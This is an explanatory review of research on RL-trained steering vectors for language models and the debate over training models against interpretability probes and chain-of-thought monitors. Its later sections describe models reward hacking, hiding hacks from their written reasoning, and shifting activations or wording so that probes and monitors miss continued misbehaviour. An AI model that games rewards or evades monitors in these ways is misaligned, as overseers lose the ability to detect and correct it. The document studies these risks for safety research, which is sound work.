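Each term in the sum is the direction to move one token's activation to make the rollout more likely. Training moves the vector along this sum. Equal and opposite terms cancel, so the vector can learn only changes that help on average across tokens.

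Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors this way for mathematics in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers of width 4,096, so its vectors contain 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameters. Even the smallest LoRA adapter, rank 1, has at least 3 million parameters for a Llama model of this size, according to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

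| What training changes | Trained numbers | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 8 billion | 16 GB |
| Rank-1 LoRA | About 3 million | 6 MB |
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 0.26 MB |
| One vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.008 MB |

The trainer still has to generate every rollout and pass gradients back through the frozen layers, so the saving is mostly in memory and storage.

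### How much of full training the vectors recover

Sinii and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K or on MATH, a harder set of problems. The reward was 1 if an answer was correct and enclosed in a box, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the gain from the vectors as a share of the gain from training all the weights.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | All weights | Share of full gain |
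|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 88% |
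| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% | 92% |

These shares are high, but they probably overstate what the vectors achieve. An untrained model that scores 1% on school arithmetic is presumably failing to box its answers, so any method that teaches the format will recover much of the gain. Where the vectors beat full training, Sinii and colleagues credit the regularising effect of training so few parameters. But they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the full run may have been poorly tuned.

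They add that LoRA always closes the gap where vectors fall short. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH it closed less than half of it.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* repeats the comparison using a larger Qwen model and six mathematics benchmarks. The first two columns show how much the untrained model's scores depend on the sampling method.

| Model | Untrained, sampled | Untrained, most likely token | Vectors, sampled | All weights, sampled |
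|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors recovered about 96% of the full gain for both models. But always choosing the most likely token, with no training, gives about a third of that gain for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama, so much of what either kind of training did was make the model less random. The vectors still recovered 95% of the remaining gain for Qwen and 88% for Llama.

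### What the vectors do

Sinii and colleagues compared each layer's vector with the directions the model uses to output each token, then asked a language model to group the 50 closest tokens by topic. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector early in the network was close to programming terms and people's names, one in the middle was close to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and one toward the end was close to "because" and "therefore".

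This is weak evidence for a process of checking steps and then connecting them. A language model that has to find themes in 50 tokens will usually find some, so the tokens nearest to random vectors would be a useful control. Sinii and colleagues also point out that later layers transform the early vectors before those vectors affect any output.

The experiments in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* are more informative because they train one vector at a single layer and then test what it changes. The last layer is the easiest to understand. If $u_v$ is the output direction for token $v$, adding $s$ raises that token's logit by $u_v^\top s$ in every context (leaving aside the final normalisation). The odds between two tokens $a$ and $b$ are therefore multiplied by the same factor everywhere:

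$$\exp\big((u_a-u_b)^\top s\big).$$

Suppose a constant push multiplies the odds of the word "To" by 20. Where the model already gives "To" a probability of 10%, the probability rises to 69%. Where it is 0.01%, it rises only to 0.2%, which hardly matters. The push therefore mainly affects positions where the word already had a reasonable chance of being chosen.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, and on its own it produced about half of the gain from full reinforcement learning. Appending "To" to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is roughly three-quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

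The vector one layer earlier works partly through the final layer's feed-forward network and changes more than the opening. It makes words about process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as the newlines and comment marks that begin a block of code. Vectors in the middle of the network gave the best single-layer results, about 40% for Qwen, but nobody has yet explained them in this much detail.

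A steering vector's direction predicts its effect poorly. The shift caused by an early vector soon becomes nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the end of the network, vectors from every layer except the last have shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

### How small the change can be

Later work has mostly confirmed that the change can be tiny, while also showing the limits of a fixed vector. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained vectors to imitate a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It tested five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. One vector per layer recovered more than 85% of the reinforcement-learned model's gain on most tasks. This shows that vectors can produce most of the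 gain, but not that training on a reward would find them.

The vectors did much worse when the model to be imitated had not come from reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. They also did badly at layers near the output, where LoRA still worked. Cai and colleagues traced the second problem by letting the strength of the vector depend on the activation:

$$h\leftarrow h+b\,\sigma(a^\top h).$$

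The direction $b$ stays fixed, but the gate $\sigma(a^\top h)$ can switch it on for some tokens and off for others. The gate improved results at all four late layers tested, while a constant-strength version with the same number of parameters did not. Late vectors evidently lack the ability to respond to context, which is consistent with a last-layer vector acting as a constant push towards certain words.

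Training can also find more than one effective direction. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On a science benchmark, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* had found that two orthogonal vectors in the middle of Qwen didn't match the original. The two results may not conflict much, because Cai and colleagues' later sets were also worse than their first.

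The useful directions lie where activations normally vary little. Only 1 to 2% of a learned vector's squared length fell within the top tenth of directions by variance, compared with 10% for a random vector, so looking for the effects of training only along the main directions of variation would probably miss them. When ordinary reinforcement learning of the weights was about to collapse, activations began to shift into the high-variance directions. Cai and colleagues used this shift as a warning signal and then removed the high-variance part of the activation gradients during the update, and training stayed stable for 2,000 steps. Removing random or low-variance directions helped little, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters.

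Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters, though they changed weights instead of activations. Their method combines fixed random matrices with existing directions in the weights and trains only the mixing coefficients, which many layers can share. With 13 coefficients, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to 83%.

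The starting figure is uncertain, because the paper's larger table, with baselines taken from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Differences in prompting or answer format may explain most of the 15-point gain. That table's averages over six benchmarks are a better guide. The untrained model averages 40.3%, compared with 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after training all the weights.

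Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout, whereas a written solution contains many bits that supervised training also pushes the model to store. In the GSM8K runs, 7,500 problems with four rollouts each over three passes give at most 90,000 bits. The vectors, one per layer of Llama-3.1-8B, can together hold 2.1 million bits. On this account, they have more than enough capacity, at least for problems close to what the model can already do. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen, which needed fewer parameters than Llama, may have been pretrained on similar problems.

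### A vector from one gradient estimate

*Policy Gradient Steering* skips the training run. It scores a small batch of behaviour and uses the policy gradient once to build a vector that a developer can add, rescale or remove. The reward can be anything that one can compute for an action, such as 1 for each completed pass in simulated football. If $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards and $b$ is a baseline, the vector is

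$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big],$$

where $o_t$ is what the policy observes and $a_t$ is the action it takes. Batches from another policy also need an importance ratio.

The strength comes from a limit on how far the policy may move. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ changes the action probabilities by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\alpha^2 v^\top Fv$, where $F$ measures how sensitive those probabilities are to the activation. Setting this equal to a budget $\varepsilon$ gives

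$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top Fv}}.$$

With $v^\top Fv=0.05$ and a budget of 0.1, the strength is 2.

The method can find a direction that a difference of means misses. For example, if a policy takes the upper route at a fork with probability 0.4, its activation at the fork is the same whichever way it then goes, so the difference of means is zero. But if $d$ is the direction that favours the upper route, the gradient of the log-probability is $0.6d$ for going up and $-0.4d$ for going down. With a reward of +1 for going up and −1 for going down, the average of the two reward-weighted gradients is $0.5d$.

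In a small gridworld built around such a fork, the new vector raised the share of upper routes from 43% to 82%, while a difference of means left it at 41%. Likewise, two language model rollouts with identical text up to some token have identical activations up to that point. A difference of means therefore captures what follows a choice, which may not be what causes it.

The other tests also used policies for games. The chess test used three vectors, one each for forks, pins and skewers, and each derived from 40 puzzles. Each vector made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely on average, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely. The vectors combine well, but they may share a general push towards tactical moves, which would also explain why they seem to reinforce each other.

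The football results are much less reliable. One team's completed passes rose from 6 to about 30 per match, similar to the result with LoRA. In a wider test of four teams and three target behaviours, the vectors increased the target behaviour in only five of twelve cases, and one team completed 28 passes instead of 70 when steered to pass more. Some of this is noise, since each case had only five matches, but these results give little reason to expect the method to work on long rollouts from a language model.

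### Choosing a feature at every token

A fixed steering vector can't adapt to context. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) therefore trained a second, smaller network to choose the steering at each token, while keeping the main model, Gemma 2 2B, frozen.

The controller's state is the activation at one layer for the current token. Its action is to pick one of about 16,000 SAE features, whose direction $d_j$ the method then adds at a fixed strength:

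$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+c\,d_j.$$

The controller receives its reward once the answer is finished. For most tasks the reward is 1 for a correct answer, and for harmful requests it comes from a classifier that detects refusals. PPO trains the controller together with a critic that predicts the reward from the same activation.

A mask limits which features the controller can choose, to stop it from settling on the same few. Each answer starts with a small set of available features, such as those that are often active. Any other feature that becomes active on its own is added to the set for the rest of that answer. The controller is therefore mostly limited to amplifying things the model has already begun to represent.

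The gains are modest. The model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 52.1% to 55.4%, but restricting its answers to the letters A to D accounts for nearly all of this. In a matched comparison, the restriction alone gave 55.19% and the controller 55.55%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by one point. The table gives the two largest gains, on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and on refusals of harmful requests from HarmBench.

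| How the feature is chosen | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| At random, with the mask | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| The most active feature | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| By the controller, without the mask | 62.6% | 48.7% |
| By the controller, with the mask | 65.9% | 49.1% |

Learning seems to help on BBQ. On HarmBench, amplifying almost anything produces most of the gain, and the unsteered score varied by about 9 points between seeds. The same classifier supplied the reward and graded the result, so the controller may have learned wording that the classifier merely counts as a refusal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing such wording from real refusals would need a different grader.

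The method's advantage is that it logs which feature it amplified at each token. If two runs share a prefix and only one reaches the right answer, the log shows the token at which the choice of feature made the difference. This is causal evidence because the feature is what changed. But it doesn't show that the unsteered model uses that feature to solve the problem, or that a different feature wouldn't have worked as well. The HarmBench result for random features is a reason not to read much into each choice. Feature labels are also often inaccurate, and the log can't include concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary.

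Cho and colleagues also tested controllers on tasks they weren't trained on. The MMLU controller cut GSM8K accuracy by 10.3 points, while the GSM8K controller left MMLU accuracy unchanged. They take this as a sign of partly shared computation, because shortcuts alone should do equal harm in both directions. A simpler explanation is that a GSM8K answer is hundreds of tokens long and an MMLU answer is only one, so the MMLU controller had far more chances to do damage on GSM8K.

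The controller adds tens of millions of parameters to the model, an increase of 3.3 to 3.8%. It is larger than a steering vector but provides a more detailed record.

### Monitoring, removing and trusting a learned vector

Removing a learned vector restores the original model exactly, which isn't guaranteed after training the weights. A developer can also move the vector to a related model, with mixed results. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors. A developer therefore needs to test the vector again on each new version of a model and may need to train a new one.

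Steering at a single layer is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a probe working. A vector at layer 20 can't affect the activations at layer 15, so a probe there gives any text exactly the score it would have given before training. It behaves like a frozen reader without the cost of a second model. At layer 20 itself, a linear probe's score becomes

$$w^\top(h+s)+b=(w^\top h+b)+w^\top s.$$

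On a given text, every token's score shifts by the same known amount, which the developer can subtract. Past layer 20, the shift is not guaranteed to be uniform or known. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against a policy under pressure from the probe, but the uniform shift follows directly from the order of the layers.

Understanding the vector is harder than removing it. Training selects whatever vector raises the reward, whether or not it matches a concept we can name. *Policy Gradient Steering* likewise notes that its vectors' effects on behaviour don't establish what the vectors mean. If a developer compared a new vector with a known direction for reward hacking and found no overlap, the new vector could still cause reward hacking, because nearly orthogonal vectors at different layers can produce similar outputs. Running the steered model and examining what it does is the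 better test.

It is also unclear whether vectors can give a model new skills. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens skills the model already has, but they assume that a vector can only amplify existing features, which nearly presupposes that conclusion. Their training also requires the model to succeed sometimes before it can learn, so these experiments could hardly have produced a wholly new skill by any method. Cai and colleagues' failures with other kinds of teacher suggest that fixed vectors would work poorly if the required change depended heavily on context.

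A reward hack may be easier for a vector to learn than a skill. A hack and an honest solution with the same advantage count equally in the gradient above, as they do when the weights are trained. But replacing the test function is nearly the same move on every problem, which suits a vector that applies the same push everywhere, while solving the problem requires different steps each time. Deng and colleagues delayed hacking by confining updates to a few directions, but they took those directions from clean examples, and here the reward determines the direction. None of these projects trained vectors in an environment with a known loophole. Doing so in the `run_tests()` environment could show, with little compute, whether a small capacity protects against hacking or favours it.

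## The dispute over training on interpretability tools

A developer can use a probe to train a model or to check the finished model. The public dispute is mainly about whether the same tool can do both. It began with chains of thought and has since moved to activations. Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a TIME article from November 2026, that the risk of losing monitorability has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

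### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, named the taboo in March 2025: "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." The phrase has since recurred as a heading in his newsletter, for instance in *AI #177 Part 2* in July 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had given the reason for the taboo in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He thinks the practice deserves its bad reputation but defends one version of it.

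Critics of training on interpretability tools argue that if a model is penalised for thoughts a detector finds, the penalty will fall if those thoughts stop, but also if they continue in a form the detector misses. If the detector finds nothing after training, that is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be without the penalty.

Suppose a monitor flags a share $r$ of bad rollouts and never flags a good one. When it doesn't flag a rollout, the odds that the rollout is bad fall to $1-r$ times what they were before. At $r=0.9$, the odds fall by 90%. If training lowers $r$ to 0.4, they fall by only 40%.

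Training can still be worthwhile if it makes bad behaviour much rarer. With $p$ for the share of rollouts that are bad, and primes for the values after training, undetected misbehaviour falls only if

$$p'(1-r') < p(1-r).$$

If training cuts bad rollouts from 20% to 5% of the total but the monitor's recall drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the share of all rollouts that are bad and undetected rises from 2% to 3%, even though three-quarters of the misbehaviour has gone. If training had cut bad rollouts to 3% with the same drop in recall, that share would have fallen to 1.8%. The critics' case therefore depends on quantities that researchers can measure only if they have another way to find the misbehaviour the monitor misses.

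According to Longterm Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*, which summarises the 2025 essay, Mowshowitz's argument drew on an OpenAI paper by Baker and colleagues about monitoring chains of thought. That paper is a standard reference for the finding that training a model against a monitor can change what the monitor detects without stopping the bad behaviour.

Google has since published figures for this effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small run, separate from any production model, that trained on the chain of thought. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, talk of hacking stayed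 roughly constant.

A monitor that flagged every hack the model mentioned would have caught 89% of all hacks at the start of this run and 64% at the end. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, and both sides of the inequality moved in the wrong direction.

This result may not carry over to activations. The policy samples its written reasoning, so a reward can directly lower the probability of each word about hacking, whether or not the hacking stops. Activations aren't sampled, and the closest equivalent is an attached probe score, which sends gradients into them. A detached score doesn't act on the activations directly, although Wong and colleagues argue that it is enough to teach a policy to shift them.

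### Intentional design

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, argues that developers should use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. He writes that developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. He calls this guess-and-check and wants to replace it with continuous correction during training.

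The essay's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate language. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire scores each SAE feature by how the update would affect it. If $z_{j,t}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$, $d_j$ is its direction and $L$ is the loss, the score is

$$a_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{j,t}\; d_j^\top\nabla_{h_t}L.$$

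Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative score means the update would, to a first approximation, strengthen the feature. The features in the example include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A person, or a language model following written principles, could choose which of these features the model being trained should learn.

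Goodfire agrees with its critics that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept. The company's principle is therefore not to fight backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. The essay mentions algorithms that can select what a model learns without this problem. It doesn't describe one in detail, but it names preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing as inspirations.

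The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asks whether choosing among parts of a gradient really differs from penalising bad thoughts. One reply in the discussion is that the two would differ only if the developer could correctly interpret every part. Since nobody can, the pressure moves into the parts nobody understands.

Current tools are incomplete, as this objection states, but that doesn't mean the unwanted behaviour will return through the unexplained parts. That depends on whether the model needs the behaviour to reduce its loss. A model has to learn pirate speech to predict pirate text well, but it doesn't have to cheat to pass unit tests if it can solve the problem.

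Goodfire's main evidence is its own work on hallucinations. The reward probes from *Features as Rewards* still worked equally well on the policy after training. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the probes read a frozen model during training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. The result does show that a probe can still work after a useful amount of training when the reward comes from probes on a frozen model.

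The proposal to reserve interpretability for testing finished models is a harder problem for Goodfire. Goodfire associates it with *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, but a test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

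This plan's weakness is that different tools can fail together. Something similar happened with text judges in Wong and colleagues' runs, where the held-out judges lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge used in training. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and it is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against a probe and then checked it with an activation oracle.

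Some critics also see guess-and-check as a safeguard, because it gives them some assurance that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good. However, a developer who trains eight models and releases the one that passes an audit is also selecting for models that fool the audit. As with best-of-N sampling, choosing among eight models applies far less optimisation pressure than thousands of updates against a probe.

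### Nanda's case for studying it

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Wong and colleagues' studies, makes a more limited claim in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He doesn't know whether using internal signals to train frontier models would be good overall, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

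His first reason is that some goals are easier to specify with a model's internals than with its outputs. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model did the right thing for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test. He also points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers conventionally train on outputs and avoid training on chains of thought, but he sees no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits and treats the question as an empirical one.

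A commenter replied that the important difference is having a held-out detector, meaning one not used in training. After training against bad behaviour, a developer can still look for warning signs in the chain of thought, and then in the internals. If training has already used the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the developer has nowhere else to look for warning signs.

Nanda answered that there is more than one way to detect a concept in a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work, and a probe for a different concept might be unaffected. Fel and colleagues' results support this, since new linear probes recovered the penalised concept in most of their experiments. They also accept that the failures critics predicted do occur.

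However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the concept. These are easy to get for opening a forbidden file, but a developer may have no confirmed examples of a model hiding a long-term plan, which is the sort of case where a held-out detector would matter most. The refitting results therefore resolve the objection for misbehaviour that researchers already know how to produce and label, but provide much less evidence about other misbehaviour.

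Nanda also questions how much would be lost by training on interpretability tools, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with new models) to be experimental. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that interpretability already works as a test, but it's a poor argument for using the same lie detectors in training. An unreliable detector is usually more dangerous as a reward than as one test among several, because the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

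### Who has to prove what

The same commenter worried that if an internal detector seemed to solve reward hacking, a company might adopt it without checking whether it had damaged other detectors. The commenter thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, and expected companies to keep using any valuable method until someone demonstrated harm.

Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily run the necessary experiments, and he would probably assign one to a student. He adds that, besides obfuscation, critics would have to show either that the method breaks the evaluation without improving behaviour or that the tools it breaks are important. This standard is hard to meet, because the tools may become important only after companies have built the method into their training. Outside researchers may also learn little about a company's own training run from an experiment on a small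 open model.

Nanda doesn't expect frontier companies to train on internals soon, because it would complicate highly optimised training systems. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe score to a reinforcement learning reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying, but he still expects companies to avoid the added complexity unless the gain is large. Researchers still disagree about how the easiest version to build, a detached score from the current policy, affects activations.

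He thinks training a model to write cleaner code or adapt to a user's culture is unlikely to damage a deception probe. He considers training against reward hacking riskier, because a model may represent hacking and deception in similar ways.

### How directly a method presses on the probe

Methods of training on interpretability tools differ in how a policy can lower its score while continuing to misbehave, though opponents often discuss them as a single technique. The table orders the methods from the most direct pressure on the probe to the least.

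| Source of the reward or penalty | Ways the score can fall while the behaviour continues |
|---|---|
| Attached score from the current policy | Gradients move the activations; activations drift; wording changes |
| Detached score from the current policy | Activations drift; wording changes |
| Frozen reader | Wording changes |
| Separate systems for beliefs and values | The value system avoids thoughts or situations that the probe detects |

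One commenter on Nanda's essay disputed this order, expecting a reinforcement learning reward to be worse than gradients through the probe. On this view, gradients mostly break the one probe they pass through, whereas a reward teaches the model to avoid probes more generally. Nanda countered that reward models have long worked much like a probe on a model's final layer, without obviously ruining interpretability. Those reward models usually read a model separate from the one being trained, though, so they fit the third row better than the second.

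Fel and colleagues' results support the order in the table, since attached scores damaged the original probe most. But Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors showed that a model can still evade even a frozen reader through its wording.

Byrnes defends the version in the last row. One part of the system learns beliefs about the world, and another learns what to value. A probe on the beliefs contributes to the reward, but that reward updates only the values, so it can't train the system to encode its beliefs in a form the probe misses. The system might still learn to avoid thoughts that trigger the probe, so the separation doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

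Current language models don't separate beliefs from values, because the same weights store what the model knows and determine what it does. Training a steering vector at one late layer comes closest, since it leaves probes on earlier layers unaffected, but it only separates early layers from late ones.

Nanda expects refitting a probe during training to improve behaviour, but worries that it puts pressure on the model to stop being probeable at all. If the probe is fixed, the policy can avoid the penalty by moving the concept to a new direction, where a later probe can find it. Refitting the probe as the concept moves instead rewards the policy for representing the concept in a way that no probe of that kind can detect.

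A commenter disagreed with the last step, arguing that if a concept has already moved once and a new linear probe found it, it will most likely make another move of the same kind. There is evidence for both views. Linear probes still found harmfulness after long training with refitted probes, while frequent updates to a blocked direction in a small network left the concept readable only by a nonlinear probe. Neither experiment shows what a large model would do after thousands of refits.

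### Keeping an independent check

Some people would allow the practice under certain conditions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that a company evaluate the version of the model from just before this kind of training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make the old version equally available. The concern is that many rounds of training could leave the model with only the bad behaviours that interpretability tools miss, because training with the tools removes the behaviours they catch while further capabilities training creates new ones.

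Detectors remain usable on a version of the model saved before training on its internals. But examining that version can't reveal a behaviour that appeared later, and reward hacking often develops during the same reinforcement learning that improves capabilities. Keeping an old version works best if training on internals comes last and is short, so that the two versions differ in little else.

Another proposal is to ask the model to try again when a monitor flags an action, and to train only on the second attempt. The monitor should keep flagging first attempts at about the same rate, and a falling rate would be a sign to the developer that training had also changed them. RLFR comes close to this design, and the small drop in errors in its policy's original answers suggests that some of the effect spreads to first attempts.

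Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor or labels, so the policy has no particular detector to evade. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. In models without such damage, it also helped text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. The method might repair some of the harm that training against a monitor causes, but it doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour.

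### Whether larger models make it safer or riskier

Goodfire's November experiments used models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth. Thomas Fel told him that larger models should have cleaner representations of concepts, which would make probes more accurate. A more accurate probe has fewer errors for a model to exploit. But a larger model may need fewer examples to find the remaining errors, as Cundy and Gleave warn, and may have more ways to encode the same concept. No experiment has measured these effects together across a wide range of model sizes.

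Another argument favors starting this training early. A sophisticated deceiver might fool a detector, but a model may have to become an unsophisticated deceiver first. If the detector catches deception at that stage, training could steer the model away from it before the model is capable of hiding it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because evasion doesn't require sophistication. Even Wong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy found hacks that the probe misjudged.

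McGrath himself treats monitorability as an open problem. He told Booth that the method could be among the biggest advances in alignment if Goodfire scales it and overcomes any loss of monitorability. In his 2026 essay, he describes the proposed solutions as hypothetical and calls for extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

### What developers have disclosed

The clearest public statements are about probes on finished models. Google's work on misuse probes informed the probes now used in Gemini, and Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag problems before an answer reaches the user. Neither use puts optimization pressure on the probe during training, although a developer would introduce some by later training on the flagged conversations.

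The Gemini 4 Argon safety card is unusually specific about written reasoning. But the passage that Cheng quotes contains no promise about how Google will train future models, and it doesn't cover activations.

Less is documented about the other companies. A commenter on Nanda's essay claims that Anthropic originally optimised against chains of thought, and that OpenAI still does so through a method called deliberative alignment, without having shown that this avoids obfuscation. These are one critic's descriptions, not company statements. Cheng observed in late 2026 that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of the company's highest-priority goals, included no goal for alignment.

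None of these statements confirms or rules out the use of probe scores in training a production model, and none includes a commitment to keep a particular internal detector out of training. These omissions aren't evidence for or against companies training on model internals.

Goodfire's commercial position adds to the suspicion, because some critics believe its investors must expect it to sell training methods to frontier companies. Nanda doubts this, partly because a large company could rediscover the methods for less than Goodfire would need to charge. He expects companies that fine-tune open models are more likely to be customers. Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, so people outside the largest laboratories may be the first to use these methods commercially.

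Mowshowitz doesn't want governments to enforce his rule. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he firmly opposes laws about training techniques, because governments would be too slow to undo a bad requirement and developers would find ways around a ban. The rule would therefore be a professional norm, and outsiders can check whether companies follow it only if the companies disclose which internal signals they train on and which they keep out of training.
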